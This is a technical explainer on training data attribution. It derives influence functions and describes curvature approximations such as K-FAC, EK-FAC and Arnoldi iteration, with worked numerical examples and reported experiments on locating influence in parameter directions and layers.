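# Which parts of a model each training example affects: decomposing gradients, curvature and influence into parameter directions

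## Gradients, curvature and influence functions

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a machine learning model. The example may be a labelled image or a passage of text, and the behaviour may be a wrong classification or a sentence that a language model produces. The most direct test is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the two models, but doing this for every example behind a large model would take too much computation. Researchers estimate the outcome instead. One of their main tools is the influence function, a statistical technique from the 1970s that Koh and Liang (2017) brought to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

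An influence function gives a single numerical score for each pair of a training example and a query, which is the case where someone observed the behaviour. The score measures how much the example mattered and whether it helped or harmed, but not where in the model the effect lies. Models can have billions of parameters (the weights set by training), and two examples can have the same score because they changed entirely different parameters.

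To find which parts of a model each training example affects, some researchers start by choosing a part to study. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes recent work that traces individual neurons and attention heads back to the training data that shaped them. Other methods break gradients or curvature into a small set of parameter directions, without choosing a part in advance, and describe each example by the few directions it involves.

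### Gradients and curvature

We write $\theta$ for the list of a model's $D$ parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ for its loss on an example $z$. The loss is high when the model predicts $z$ badly. For a language model, the loss on a text is the negative log probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word), summed over the text.

The per-example gradient $g_z = \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$ has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as that parameter increases. If an entry is 3, raising the parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, usually for a batch of examples. Some methods use the gradient of another output measure instead of the loss, such as the log-probability of a chosen answer.

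A parameter-space direction is a vector with one entry per parameter. Adding a small multiple of it to $\theta$ changes many weights together, and its dot product with $g_z$ is the resulting rate of change in the loss on $z$. "Component" here means any direction that a method has learned from data. Papers also use "atom", "subnetwork" or "pseudo-Fisher vector".

The gradient is a slope, and curvature is how fast the slope changes along a direction. The Hessian collects this information in a $D \times D$ matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss:

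$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta^2 L(z_i,\theta).$$

Along a direction $v$ of length one, the curvature is $v^\top H v$. The eigenvectors of $H$ are the directions for which $Hv$ is a multiple of $v$, and that multiple, the eigenvalue, is the curvature along $v$. They are at right angles to one another, and near a minimum a step along one doesn't change the slope along the others. Even a short step along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue raises the training loss a lot, while a long step along one with an eigenvalue close to zero barely changes it.

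### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang start from parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average training loss $R(\theta)$. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, and the minimiser shifts:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta).$$

At a minimum the slope is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

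Now differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$. By the chain rule the left-hand term becomes $H$ times the rate at which the minimiser moves. The other term becomes $g_z$, because the rest of it still carries a factor of $\epsilon$ and vanishes. This leaves

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + g_z = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g_z.$$

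The vector $H^{-1}g_z$ is a preconditioned gradient, meaning one rescaled by curvature. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian stretches the parts of $g_z$ along flat directions and shrinks the parts along curved ones. Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. In directions where a step would hardly raise their loss, resistance is low and $z$ can shift the parameters further.

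For a query $q$ with gradient $g_q$, one more use of the chain rule turns the parameter shift into a change in the query's loss:

$$I(z,q) = -\,g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z.$$

A positive value means that extra weight on $z$ raises the query's loss, so $z$ is harmful to the query, and a negative value means that $z$ is helpful. Each of the $n$ training examples has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the predicted change in the query's loss is $+\frac{1}{n}\, g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$.

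Papers report different versions of the score, so comparing scores across papers requires checking the convention. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines the score by down-weighting the example and so drops the minus sign. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) keeps the minus sign but measures the log-probability of the query's completion instead of its loss, and in its results a positive score marks a helpful text.

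Two training examples can have the same influence score even though they affect different parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters and a diagonal Hessian, with curvature 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, and the query's gradient is $(2, 1)$. Training example A has gradient $(2, 0)$ and example B has gradient $(0, 1)$. A's score is $-(2 \times 2)/4 = -1$, and B's is $-(1 \times 1)/1 = -1$, although A shifts only the first parameter and B only the second. B's gradient is half as long as A's, but B has the same score because its gradient points in a direction of lower curvature.

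### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation needs $\hat\theta$ to be a minimum, $H$ to be invertible, and the change in the training example's weight to be small enough for a linear approximation. Koh and Liang meet the first two conditions by assuming that the average loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies this assumption, but neural networks do not.

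Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, either to save computing power or to avoid overfitting. The gradient at the final parameters is then not zero, and $H$ may have negative eigenvalues. Retraining without $z$ would not isolate the effect of $z$ either, since much of the resulting change would come from training for longer.

A large network also has more parameters than its data can determine, so many settings fit the data equally well. $H$ has zero eigenvalues along the directions that connect these settings, so it has no inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) concludes that the classical formula is undefined for such networks.

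The small-change assumption holds better for one example among millions than for a group of examples. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that the error of the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the training set.

The usual repair replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The matrix $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. It treats the network's outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the parameters, and keeps only the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For the common loss functions its eigenvalues are never negative. The damping $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that researchers add to every eigenvalue, so that none is zero and the inverse is stable. The working formula becomes

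$$I(z,q) = -\,g_q^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_z.$$

Damping affects flat directions far more than curved ones. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.01, the inverse multiplies the gradient by 100 without damping, but only by about 9 with $\lambda = 0.1$. In a direction with eigenvalue 10, the same damping lowers the multiplier only from 0.1 to 0.099. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore partly determines which directions matter in the influence estimate.

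The repair also changes the question. Bae and colleagues showed that the damped formula approximates what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This is the result of starting from the final parameters and changing the weight on $z$, with a penalty on any departure from the model's existing predictions on the training data and another on distance from the existing weights. They split the gap between an influence estimate and true retraining into five parts:

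- the warm-start gap, because the formula starts from the trained model and retraining starts from scratch;
- the proximity gap, because damping holds the new parameters near the old ones;
- the non-convergence gap, because the developer stopped training early;
- the linearisation error of the straight-line approximation;
- the solver error, from computing the inverse only roughly.

The three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch in their experiments, so they argue that the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a different question. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to rank examples, but weaker if the aim is to learn how training produced the model. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect their estimates to miss nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. Retraining is also an imperfect standard. Sindlinger and colleagues point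 out that the effect of leaving out one example depends heavily on the randomness of the training run, and that measuring it can miss the combined effect of a group of examples.

### The Fisher matrix, K-FAC and EK-FAC

The Fisher information matrix is a way to measure curvature from the model's outputs alone. Take an input $x$ from the data, draw an output $\hat y$ from the model's own predicted distribution, and compute the gradient of the log-probability of that output. Multiply this gradient by its own transpose, and average over many draws:

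$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p(\hat y \mid x,\theta)\; \nabla_\theta \log p(\hat y \mid x,\theta)^\top\right].$$

A small parameter change $\delta$ shifts the output distribution by about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a language model with the usual outputs and loss, $F$ and $G$ are the same matrix, and papers use them interchangeably. $F$ is computed using outputs drawn from the model, without the correct answers. Substituting the training labels gives the "empirical Fisher", a different matrix that Grosse and colleagues caution has less favourable properties.

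For a model with a billion parameters, $G$ has $10^{18}$ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. Iterative methods avoid this problem by multiplying vectors by $G$ without writing the matrix out. LiSSA, the iterative method that Koh and Liang used, often takes thousands of steps to reach an accurate answer. Each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole procedure must be repeated for every new query.

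K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 for use in training, requires less computation. It is easiest to follow in a single layer, which multiplies $M$ input activations $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ with $P$ rows and $M$ columns to produce $P$ outputs $s = Wa$ (leaving out the constant term). Let $d$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $s$. The weight in row $j$ and column $i$ multiplies input $i$ and adds the result to output $j$, so its gradient is $d_j a_i$. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore $d\,a^\top$, a rank-one matrix (a column times a row).

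The exact curvature block for this layer is the average of $aa^\top \otimes dd^\top$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. K-FAC makes two approximations. It ignores curvature between different layers. Within the layer, it treats the activations as independent of the output gradients, so that the average of the product becomes a product of averages:

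$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[dd^\top].$$

$A$ is the activation covariance and $S$ is the output-gradient covariance, both computed without subtracting the mean. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has a trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have two million in total. Inverting the approximate block only requires inverting these two smaller matrices.

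The approximation also gives a set of parameter directions. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\alpha_i$, and $w_j$ is an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\sigma_j$, then the rank-one matrix $w_j u_i^\top$ is an eigenvector of $A \otimes S$ with curvature $\alpha_i \sigma_j$. Adding a small multiple $c$ of this matrix to the weights changes the layer's output by $c\,(u_i \cdot a)\,w_j$, a shift along $w_j$ proportional to how strongly the input contains the pattern $u_i$. Curvature is high when the input pattern $u_i$ is common or strong and the model's predictions depend heavily on the output pattern $w_j$.

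The rule that curvature equals $\alpha_i \sigma_j$ is only as good as the independence assumption. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the same eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared size of the sampled gradient in that direction:

$$\Lambda_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[(w_j^\top\, \mathcal{D}W\, u_i)^2\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}W$ is the sampled gradient for the layer's weights. This needs one number per weight, which is affordable.

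The correction is particularly useful in transformers, which apply the same weight matrix at every token, so the gradient for a text is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per token. Curvature would grow in proportion to $T$ if the contributions of $T$ tokens were independent, and in proportion to $T^2$ if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues expect the contributions to be closer to independent in directions for grammatical roles, and correlated over long stretches in directions for the topic of a text. They fitted $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues on gradients summed over the whole text. They damped each layer by a tenth of its average eigenvalue. They computed the preconditioned gradient once for each query and took its dot product with the gradient of every candidate training text. This let them compute influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters,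 although they covered only the weights of the multilayer perceptron layers and treated the attention layers as fixed.

EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors. The review *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) bounds EK-FAC's error by the mismatch in eigenvalues alone, but the proof assumes that the true matrix and the approximation share eigenvectors, which K-FAC's assumptions do not guarantee. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting estimate as biased, with no simple way to improve its accuracy by using more compute. A ranking of training examples might still be roughly right despite some error in the eigenvectors, but the error is more serious for anyone who wants to interpret the eigenvectors themselves.

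### Sensitivity and influence

A gradient at the trained parameters measures how much a parameter change would alter the trained model's output on an example. It does not measure how training on that example changed the parameters. For instance, the gradient for a sentence written after training ended still identifies the parameter directions that matter for the model's output on that sentence, even though the sentence had no effect on the parameters.

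Logistic regression, which Koh and Liang use as a worked case, shows exactly how the gradient of the loss differs from the gradient of the output. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, the input be $x$ and the parameters be $\theta$. The margin $y\theta^\top x$ measures the output and grows as the model becomes more confident of the right label. Its gradient is $yx$, which has the same length however well the model fits the example. The gradient of the loss is $-yx$ multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If the model is 99% sure of the right label, the loss gradient is one hundredth as long as the margin gradient. The margin is still just as sensitive to the parameters, but extra weight on the example would change the parameters very little.

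Sensitivity also leaves out the rest of the training set. The influence function accounts for it through the inverse curvature. If a thousand other examples constrain the model along the same direction, removing one of them changes little, however sensitive the output is. But an influence function only estimates how re-weighting an example would change the finished model. Neither quantity reflects the path the parameters took during training, including an early stage when an example that is now well fitted may have changed them a lot.

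Several methods that look for components in parameter space, including those that factorise each example's Fisher matrix, measure only sensitivity. Their components can accurately describe what the model relies on for an example, but they are not evidence that training on that example changed the parameters along those components.

### What "sparse" refers to

Researchers make three separate claims with the word "sparse", and support for one is not support for the others.

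Grosse and colleagues found that in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the training texts they scanned accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. They call this measure very crude because it discards all negative influence. However, for the eight queries whose scores they plotted on the 52-billion-parameter model, no single text had an influence above 1, the level at which adding one copy of the text would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7. They conclude that the model learned these completions from many texts together.

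Another claim is that few individual parameters matter, so that a researcher could list the weights that an example affects and ignore the rest.

Most of the component methods rest on the claim that only a few directions matter, but those directions can still involve every weight. For example, in the layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the single K-FAC direction $w_j u_i^\top$ will usually have a non-zero entry for each of the million weights. If an example's gradient lies along this direction, it has only one non-zero component in the K-FAC basis, even though it is not sparse in the weights.

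Sparse dictionary learning is the standard technique for finding such directions. Given data vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it looks for a set of components $d_1,\dots,d_K$, and for coefficients $c_{ik}$ that are mostly zero, such that each vector is close to a combination of only a few components. A common version minimises

$$\sum_i \Big\| x_i - \sum_k c_{ik}\, d_k \Big\|^2 + \beta \sum_{i,k} |c_{ik}|,$$

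with the components held to a fixed length. The left-hand term penalises whatever the components fail to reproduce; as a share of the original vectors, this is the reconstruction error. The other term pushes coefficients to zero, and a larger $\beta$ buys fewer components per vector at the price of a worse fit. Unlike eigenvectors, the components need not be at right angles, and there may be more of them than the vectors have entries. When the data vectors are per-example gradients, each component is a parameter-space direction, and the coefficients list which examples involve it. Interpretability researchers already use a close relative, the sparse autoencoder, on a model's activations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of that field, warns that an autoencoder can reproduce the activations accurately without capturing the computation that the model performs. The same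 caution applies to gradients, because nothing in the formula requires that a step along a component change one recognisable behaviour.

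## Influence as a sum over curvature directions

An influence score is a single number that can be written as a sum with one term for each eigenvector of the curvature matrix. Each term is the part of the influence that comes from that eigenvector's direction.

Let $v_1,\dots,v_D$ be the eigenvectors, each of length one, and let $\lambda_k$ be the curvature along $v_k$. The damping keeps its symbol $\lambda$, without a subscript. Because the eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, inverting the damped matrix only requires inverting the damped curvature along each of them:

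$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1} = \sum_{k=1}^{D} \frac{v_k v_k^\top}{\lambda_k+\lambda}.$$

Putting this into the influence formula gives

$$-I(z,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{D} \frac{(v_k\cdot g_q)\,(v_k\cdot g_z)}{\lambda_k+\lambda}.$$

Because the minus sign is on the left, a positive sum means the training example $z$ helps the query $q$. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the calculation as rotating both gradients into the eigenbasis and taking their dot product in a distorted space, where the flattest directions have the most weight.

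Suppose a model has one curved direction, with curvature 4, and one flat direction, with curvature 0.25. In these directions, a training example has gradient $(2, 0.5)$ and a query has gradient $(1, 1)$. Without damping, the curved direction contributes $(1 \times 2)/4 = 0.5$ to the influence, and the flat direction contributes $(1 \times 0.5)/0.25 = 2$.

| | Curved direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
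| Curvature | 4 | 0.25 |
| Share of the squared training gradient | 94% | 6% |
| Influence term without damping | 0.5 (20%) | 2 (80%) |
| Influence term with damping 0.25 | 0.47 (32%) | 1 (68%) |

The curved direction holds almost all of the training gradient but only a fifth of the influence. A method that finds the directions holding most of a gradient can therefore miss the directions that contribute most of its influence. As the damping grows, the curved direction's share of the influence rises toward 80%, its share of the plain dot product of the two gradients.

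The split also depends on the query. If the query's gradient were $(1, 0.05)$, the terms would be 0.5 and 0.1, and the curved direction would account for 83% of the same training example's influence. If it were $(1, -0.25)$, the terms would be 0.5 and $-0.5$, and the score would be zero even though extra weight on the example would shift the model along both directions.

The individual terms are less reliable than their sum. When two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of their eigenvectors are also eigenvectors, and the two terms depend on which pair is chosen. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small error in the curvature matrix can rotate their eigenvectors within that plane. In both cases, only the sum of the terms over those directions is reliable.

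### Arnoldi influence: keeping the largest eigenvalues

For a model with a billion parameters, the sum has a billion terms, and each eigenvector has a billion entries. To speed up the calculation, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, computed only the terms with the largest eigenvalues. They did most of the computation once, on the Hessian, and reused the result for each example instead of running the iterative method LiSSA afresh each time.

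They used the Arnoldi iteration, a method from 1951 for finding eigenvalues. Like LiSSA, it needs only products of the Hessian with vectors. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector with one entry per parameter and scale it to length one.
2. Multiply the latest vector by the Hessian, estimated on a random batch of training examples (512 in most of their experiments).
3. Subtract from the product its parts along all the earlier vectors, and scale what is left to length one. This gives a new vector at right angles to the earlier ones.
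4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 200 times in their experiments. Each multiplication stretches a vector most along the directions of largest curvature, so the collected vectors come to span those directions.
5. Arrange the dot products from step 3 in a small matrix, about 200 by 200, which describes how the Hessian acts within the span of the collected vectors. Compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and keep those with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. Schioppa and colleagues kept between 10 and 100 in most tests.
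6. Convert these eigenvectors back into parameter-space directions and store them with their eigenvalues.

The method scores an example by computing the rate at which its loss changes along each stored direction. Ten directions give ten numbers, and the software never has to hold the full gradient in memory. The influence of one example on another is the dot product of their two lists, after dividing each entry of one list by the eigenvalue for that direction. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) notes that the procedure for finding the directions is also called Lanczos iteration when the matrix is symmetric, as the Hessian is.

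*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) writes out the resulting inverse, which has $1/\lambda_k$ for each direction kept and zero for the others. A zero in the inverse corresponds to infinite curvature, so the method treats the model as if no training example could move it along the discarded directions.

Schioppa and colleagues argue that discarding flat directions is harmless and can even improve the estimate. They model retraining as minimising a quadratic function whose lowest point is the predicted parameter shift. An error of size $\varepsilon$ along $v_k$ raises this function by $\frac{1}{2}\lambda_k\varepsilon^2$, which is tiny when $\lambda_k$ is small. They also argue that small eigenvalues add noise. If the Hessian estimate contains random errors that favour no direction, the variance of the predicted shift along $v_k$ is proportional to $1/\lambda_k^2$.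 In the example above, a curvature error of up to 0.05 either way puts the curved direction's term between 0.49 and 0.51, and the flat direction's between 1.67 and 2.5.

### What Arnoldi influence achieved

Schioppa and colleagues had no true influence values to compare with, so they tested whether the scores could find corrupted data. They used self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, which tends to be high for mislabelled examples because the model can fit them only by memorising them.

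Their smallest test used a network with 3,000 parameters, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. The data was MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with 20% of the labels changed at random. Arnoldi influence found the wrong labels more accurately as they kept more eigenvalues, and eventually did better than the exact Hessian. They attribute the exact Hessian's worse performance to eigenvalues close to zero, which distort its inverse. The result supports their noise argument, at least when the inverse is not damped.

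They then trained a network with 800,000 parameters on the same task. AUC is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Average precision falls when clean examples appear near the top of the ranking. TracIn sums dot products of gradients at several training checkpoints. Random projection takes dot products of gradients along random directions and ignores curvature.

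| Method | Directions | AUC | Average precision | Scoring time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 steps | all | 98.9 | 95.0 | 4,900 |
| TracIn, 10 checkpoints | all | 99.7 | 98.7 | 42 |
| Random projection | 10 | 97.2 | 87.7 | 0.2 |
| Random projection | 100 | 98.6 | 93.9 | 1.9 |
| Arnoldi | 10 | 95.0 | 84.0 | 0.2 |
| Arnoldi | 100 | 98.2 | 92.9 | 1.9 |

Arnoldi influence was thousands of times faster than LiSSA, not counting a one-off 353 seconds to find the directions. But random directions did slightly better than the top eigenvectors. Schioppa and colleagues repeated the Arnoldi run with Hessian products from the full dataset and got almost the same result, so noise from small batches was not why the eigenvectors did worse.

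Curvature helped more in machine translation. They shuffled the translations of 256 of 4,096 sentences and tried to find them with a German–English transformer. With ten directions, Arnoldi reached an average precision of 47.8, against 31.3 for random projection. With 20 directions it reached 54.4, but only 28.5 when they restricted it to the last three decoder layers. They also scored 100 million noisy sentence pairs from the web and trained a new model on the tenth with the lowest self-influence. That model reached 30.8 BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 17.8 for a model trained on all the data and 28.6 for one trained on the tenth that random projection selected.

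Their largest model was a vision transformer with 300 million parameters, and finding 200 of its eigenvalues took 15 hours. They report that Arnoldi narrowly beat random projection on mislabelled images, but their results show random projection ahead when both methods use all the parameters, with an average precision of 59.0 against 57.0 for ten directions.

### The dispute over small eigenvalues

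Arnoldi influence discards the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, even though dividing by curvature gives these directions the largest weights. Mucsányi and colleagues raise this objection in their textbook, but they also report that keeping the smallest eigenvalues instead performs worse, which they find curious.

The original result is more mixed. In an appendix, Schioppa and colleagues ran the Arnoldi iteration on the inverse Hessian, which finds the flattest directions, for the 800,000-parameter network. With ten directions, this raised the average precision from 84.0 to 91.9, but with 100 it did no better than the usual version. It was also much slower, because each step needed a 50-step LiSSA run. So when they could keep only a few directions, the flat ones worked better for this task, and the main reason to use the curved ones was that they took less computation to find.

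Their argument from the quadratic function also has a weakness, because a small error in the quadratic does not imply a small error in the influence. In the worked example, an error of 0.1 in the parameter shift raises the quadratic by 0.02 if it lies along the curved direction and by 0.00125 if it lies along the flat one. But the query's gradient is $(1, 1)$, so either error changes the influence score by 0.1. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* bounds the truncation error in terms of how fast the eigenvalues fall, but it also weights the error in each direction by that direction's curvature.

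*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) defends the method differently. When the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, the paper proposes holding the model fixed along the corresponding eigenvectors and letting it vary only along the remaining directions. Arnoldi influence does this approximately. The defence works for directions with no curvature, but a cut-off after 10 or 100 eigenvalues also freezes many directions with small but nonzero curvature.

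The most direct evidence comes from Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, who trained small networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and split the parameter space using EK-FAC's eigenvectors. They recomputed influence using only the directions with eigenvalues above a cutoff, which they lowered in tenfold steps from 0.1 to 0.00001. For each cutoff, they measured the rank correlation between the influence predictions and the outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data. Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the correlation substantially. During the iterative calculation, the correlation also kept rising after the high-curvature part had settled, while the solution was still changing along flatter directions.

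This test used small networks and approximate eigenvectors. Each set of directions also included all the more curved ones, so the experiment shows that adding flat directions helps, but doesn't show that flat directions alone would be enough. It is still better evidence about influence than the search for wrong labels because, as Mucsányi and colleagues note, a method can find wrong labels without estimating influence precisely. This is why random projection did so well in that search.

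Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also show that stopping an iterative method early suppresses flat directions. Stopping after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ has about the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. The LiSSA formula that Schioppa and colleagues give has a step size of 1, so stopping after ten steps is like adding damping of about 0.1. That would cut the term for a direction with curvature 0.01 to about a tenth of its size. The LiSSA scores in the table above are therefore not a reliable approximation of the full sum.

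The noise argument is still sound, but flat directions can be damped instead of deleted. Damping multiplies each term by $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\lambda)$. In the worked example, damping of 0.25 keeps 94% of the curved direction's term and half of the flat direction's term, while truncation would keep the curved term in full and remove the flat one. The difference may not matter much for ranking training examples. Truncation is a more serious problem for locating an effect in the parameters, because it excludes flat directions from the search, and later work on language models looks for memorised data in low-curvature directions.

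EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used, has since replaced Arnoldi influence for large models. It keeps a full set of approximate eigenvectors for every layer it covers, and damps directions with little curvature instead of discarding them. In 2026 Sindlinger and colleagues tested uncorrected gradients, K-FAC, EK-FAC and TrackStar (which estimates curvature from compressed gradients), but not Arnoldi influence.

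ASTRA, by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver. It starts from the ordinary EK-FAC estimate. Each later step compares the current estimate with Hessian products computed on real batches, then uses EK-FAC to rescale the correction so that flat directions don't converge more slowly than the rest. In their experiments, it usually converged within 200 steps.

### Influence embeddings

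Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, used the truncated sum to group examples instead of ranking them. They divided each gradient component by the square root of the curvature, so that both examples in a pair receive the same treatment. With $r$ directions kept, the embedding of an example is the short vector

$$\mu(z) = \left(\frac{v_1\cdot g_z}{\sqrt{\lambda_1}},\ \dots,\ \frac{v_r\cdot g_z}{\sqrt{\lambda_r}}\right), \qquad \mu(z)\cdot\mu(q) = \sum_{k=1}^{r}\frac{(v_k\cdot g_z)(v_k\cdot g_q)}{\lambda_k}.$$

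In the worked example, the training gradient $(2, 0.5)$ becomes $(1, 1)$ and the query gradient $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.5, 2)$. The dot product of the transformed gradients is 2.5, the same as the undamped influence.

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues wanted to find groups of test examples that a model gets wrong for the same reason. They define the reason for a prediction as the list of influences that all the training examples have on it. Each list is as long as the training set, so they cluster the embeddings instead. They prove that the squared distance between two lists is at most a constant times the squared distance between the two embeddings. Examples with similar embeddings therefore have similar lists, but examples with similar lists may have different embeddings. The guarantee covers only the directions kept, and two examples that differ only along discarded directions receive the same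 embedding.

The method, InfEmbed, runs 500 Arnoldi steps, keeps 100 directions, and groups the embeddings with K-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $K$ centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. In another version, the user sets a minimum group size and a maximum accuracy, and the algorithm repeatedly splits the data until it finds groups that meet both.

The reason this tends to group similar errors is easiest to see if the gradients come only from a classifier's last layer. Let $x$ be the input to that layer, $y$ the true label as a vector of zeros with a single one, and $p$ the predicted probabilities. The dot product of two examples' gradients is then

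$$\big((y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\big)\,(x\cdot x').$$

It is large when the model represents the two inputs similarly and also makes a similar error on both.

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues tested InfEmbed on dcbench, a collection of 1,235 models with deliberately induced errors. Each error comes from a rare class, a misleading correlation or corrupted labels in one class. The score is the share of the top ten examples in a discovered group that belong to the true group. The table gives InfEmbed's score, then the score of Domino, the best earlier method on this benchmark.

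| Data | Rare class | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| Medical images | 0.57 / 0.39 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.58 |
| Medical time series | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.90 |

On SpotCheck, a benchmark of synthetic images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the best competitor. But its rate of false discoveries was higher, at 15% compared with 7%.

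Wang, Adebayo and colleagues ran the clearest test of the link to training data on X-rays labelled with the patient's stage of bone development. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image of one stage and left the test images unchanged. In each of the three runs, the worst group that InfEmbed found consisted of test images from that stage. About 80% of the training examples with the most harmful influence on that group had the added tag, stripe or blur.

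Their examples from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are more striking but weaker as evidence. One group of errors contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks, and all the images with the most harmful influence on it showed a clock hand. But they searched for these images among the test data, which was not used to train the model. They used the embeddings to find images with related gradients, which is evidence about sensitivity, not about what the model learned from those images. They also used only the last block of layers and the output layer.

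InfEmbed can find an error only if the test data contain it, and the user must still work out which feature of the harmful training examples is responsible. It also does not interpret the 100 directions. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every dot product and distance unchanged, so any other set of perpendicular axes would give the same influence scores and clusters. Finding individually meaningful directions requires a further condition, such as sparsity, which later work on sparse coding of preconditioned gradients uses.

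## Influence on layers, neurons and concepts chosen in advance

A more direct way to locate influence is to choose a part of the model, such as a layer, neuron or attention head, and then find the training examples that affect it. Researchers often know what such a part does, which makes the result easier to interpret than a curvature eigenvector. But training may not change the model one such part at a time.

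### Layers

An influence score splits exactly into one term per layer if the curvature matrix is block-diagonal, meaning that it has zeros wherever it would connect parameters in different layers. Let $g_z^{(\ell)}$ be the entries of the gradient that belong to layer $\ell$, and let $G_\ell$ and $\lambda_\ell$ be that layer's curvature block and damping. Inverting a block-diagonal matrix only requires inverting each block, so

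$$I(z,q) = \sum_{\ell} I_\ell(z,q), \qquad I_\ell(z,q) = -\,\big(g_q^{(\ell)}\big)^\top (G_\ell + \lambda_\ell I)^{-1} g_z^{(\ell)}.$$

EK-FAC already assumes that the matrix has this form, so the layer terms take almost no extra computation. In the earlier example, training examples A and B had the same score but shifted different parameters. If the two parameters are in different layers, A's layer terms are $-1$ and $0$, and B's are $0$ and $-1$.

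The split is less accurate when layers depend on each other. Suppose two parameters in different layers each have curvature 2, and the curvature matrix entry connecting them is 1. The training example's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the query's is $(0, 1)$. The block-diagonal formula gives an influence of zero because the two gradients have no layer in common. With the full matrix, extra weight on the example shifts the parameters in the direction $(-\frac{2}{3}, \frac{1}{3})$, because the second layer adjusts to the change in the first. The influence is $\frac{1}{3}$, which means the example raises the query's loss.

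Grosse and colleagues used the split to compare influence across the layers of their 52-billion-parameter model. They averaged the layer terms over the 500 most influential training texts for each of 50 queries. The lower, middle and upper layers contributed about equally.

Influence lay mainly in the upper layers for queries involving memorised quotations or simple facts, and in the middle layers for those requiring more abstract reasoning, such as mathematics and programming.

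They also ranked the texts using the lower, middle or upper layers alone. The top texts tended to share exact words with the query when ranked by the lower or upper layers, and to share its theme when ranked by the middle layers. The choice of layers therefore changes which training texts seem most responsible for the same output. These results cover only the multilayer perceptron weights, and the separate damping for each layer also affects the size of that layer's term.

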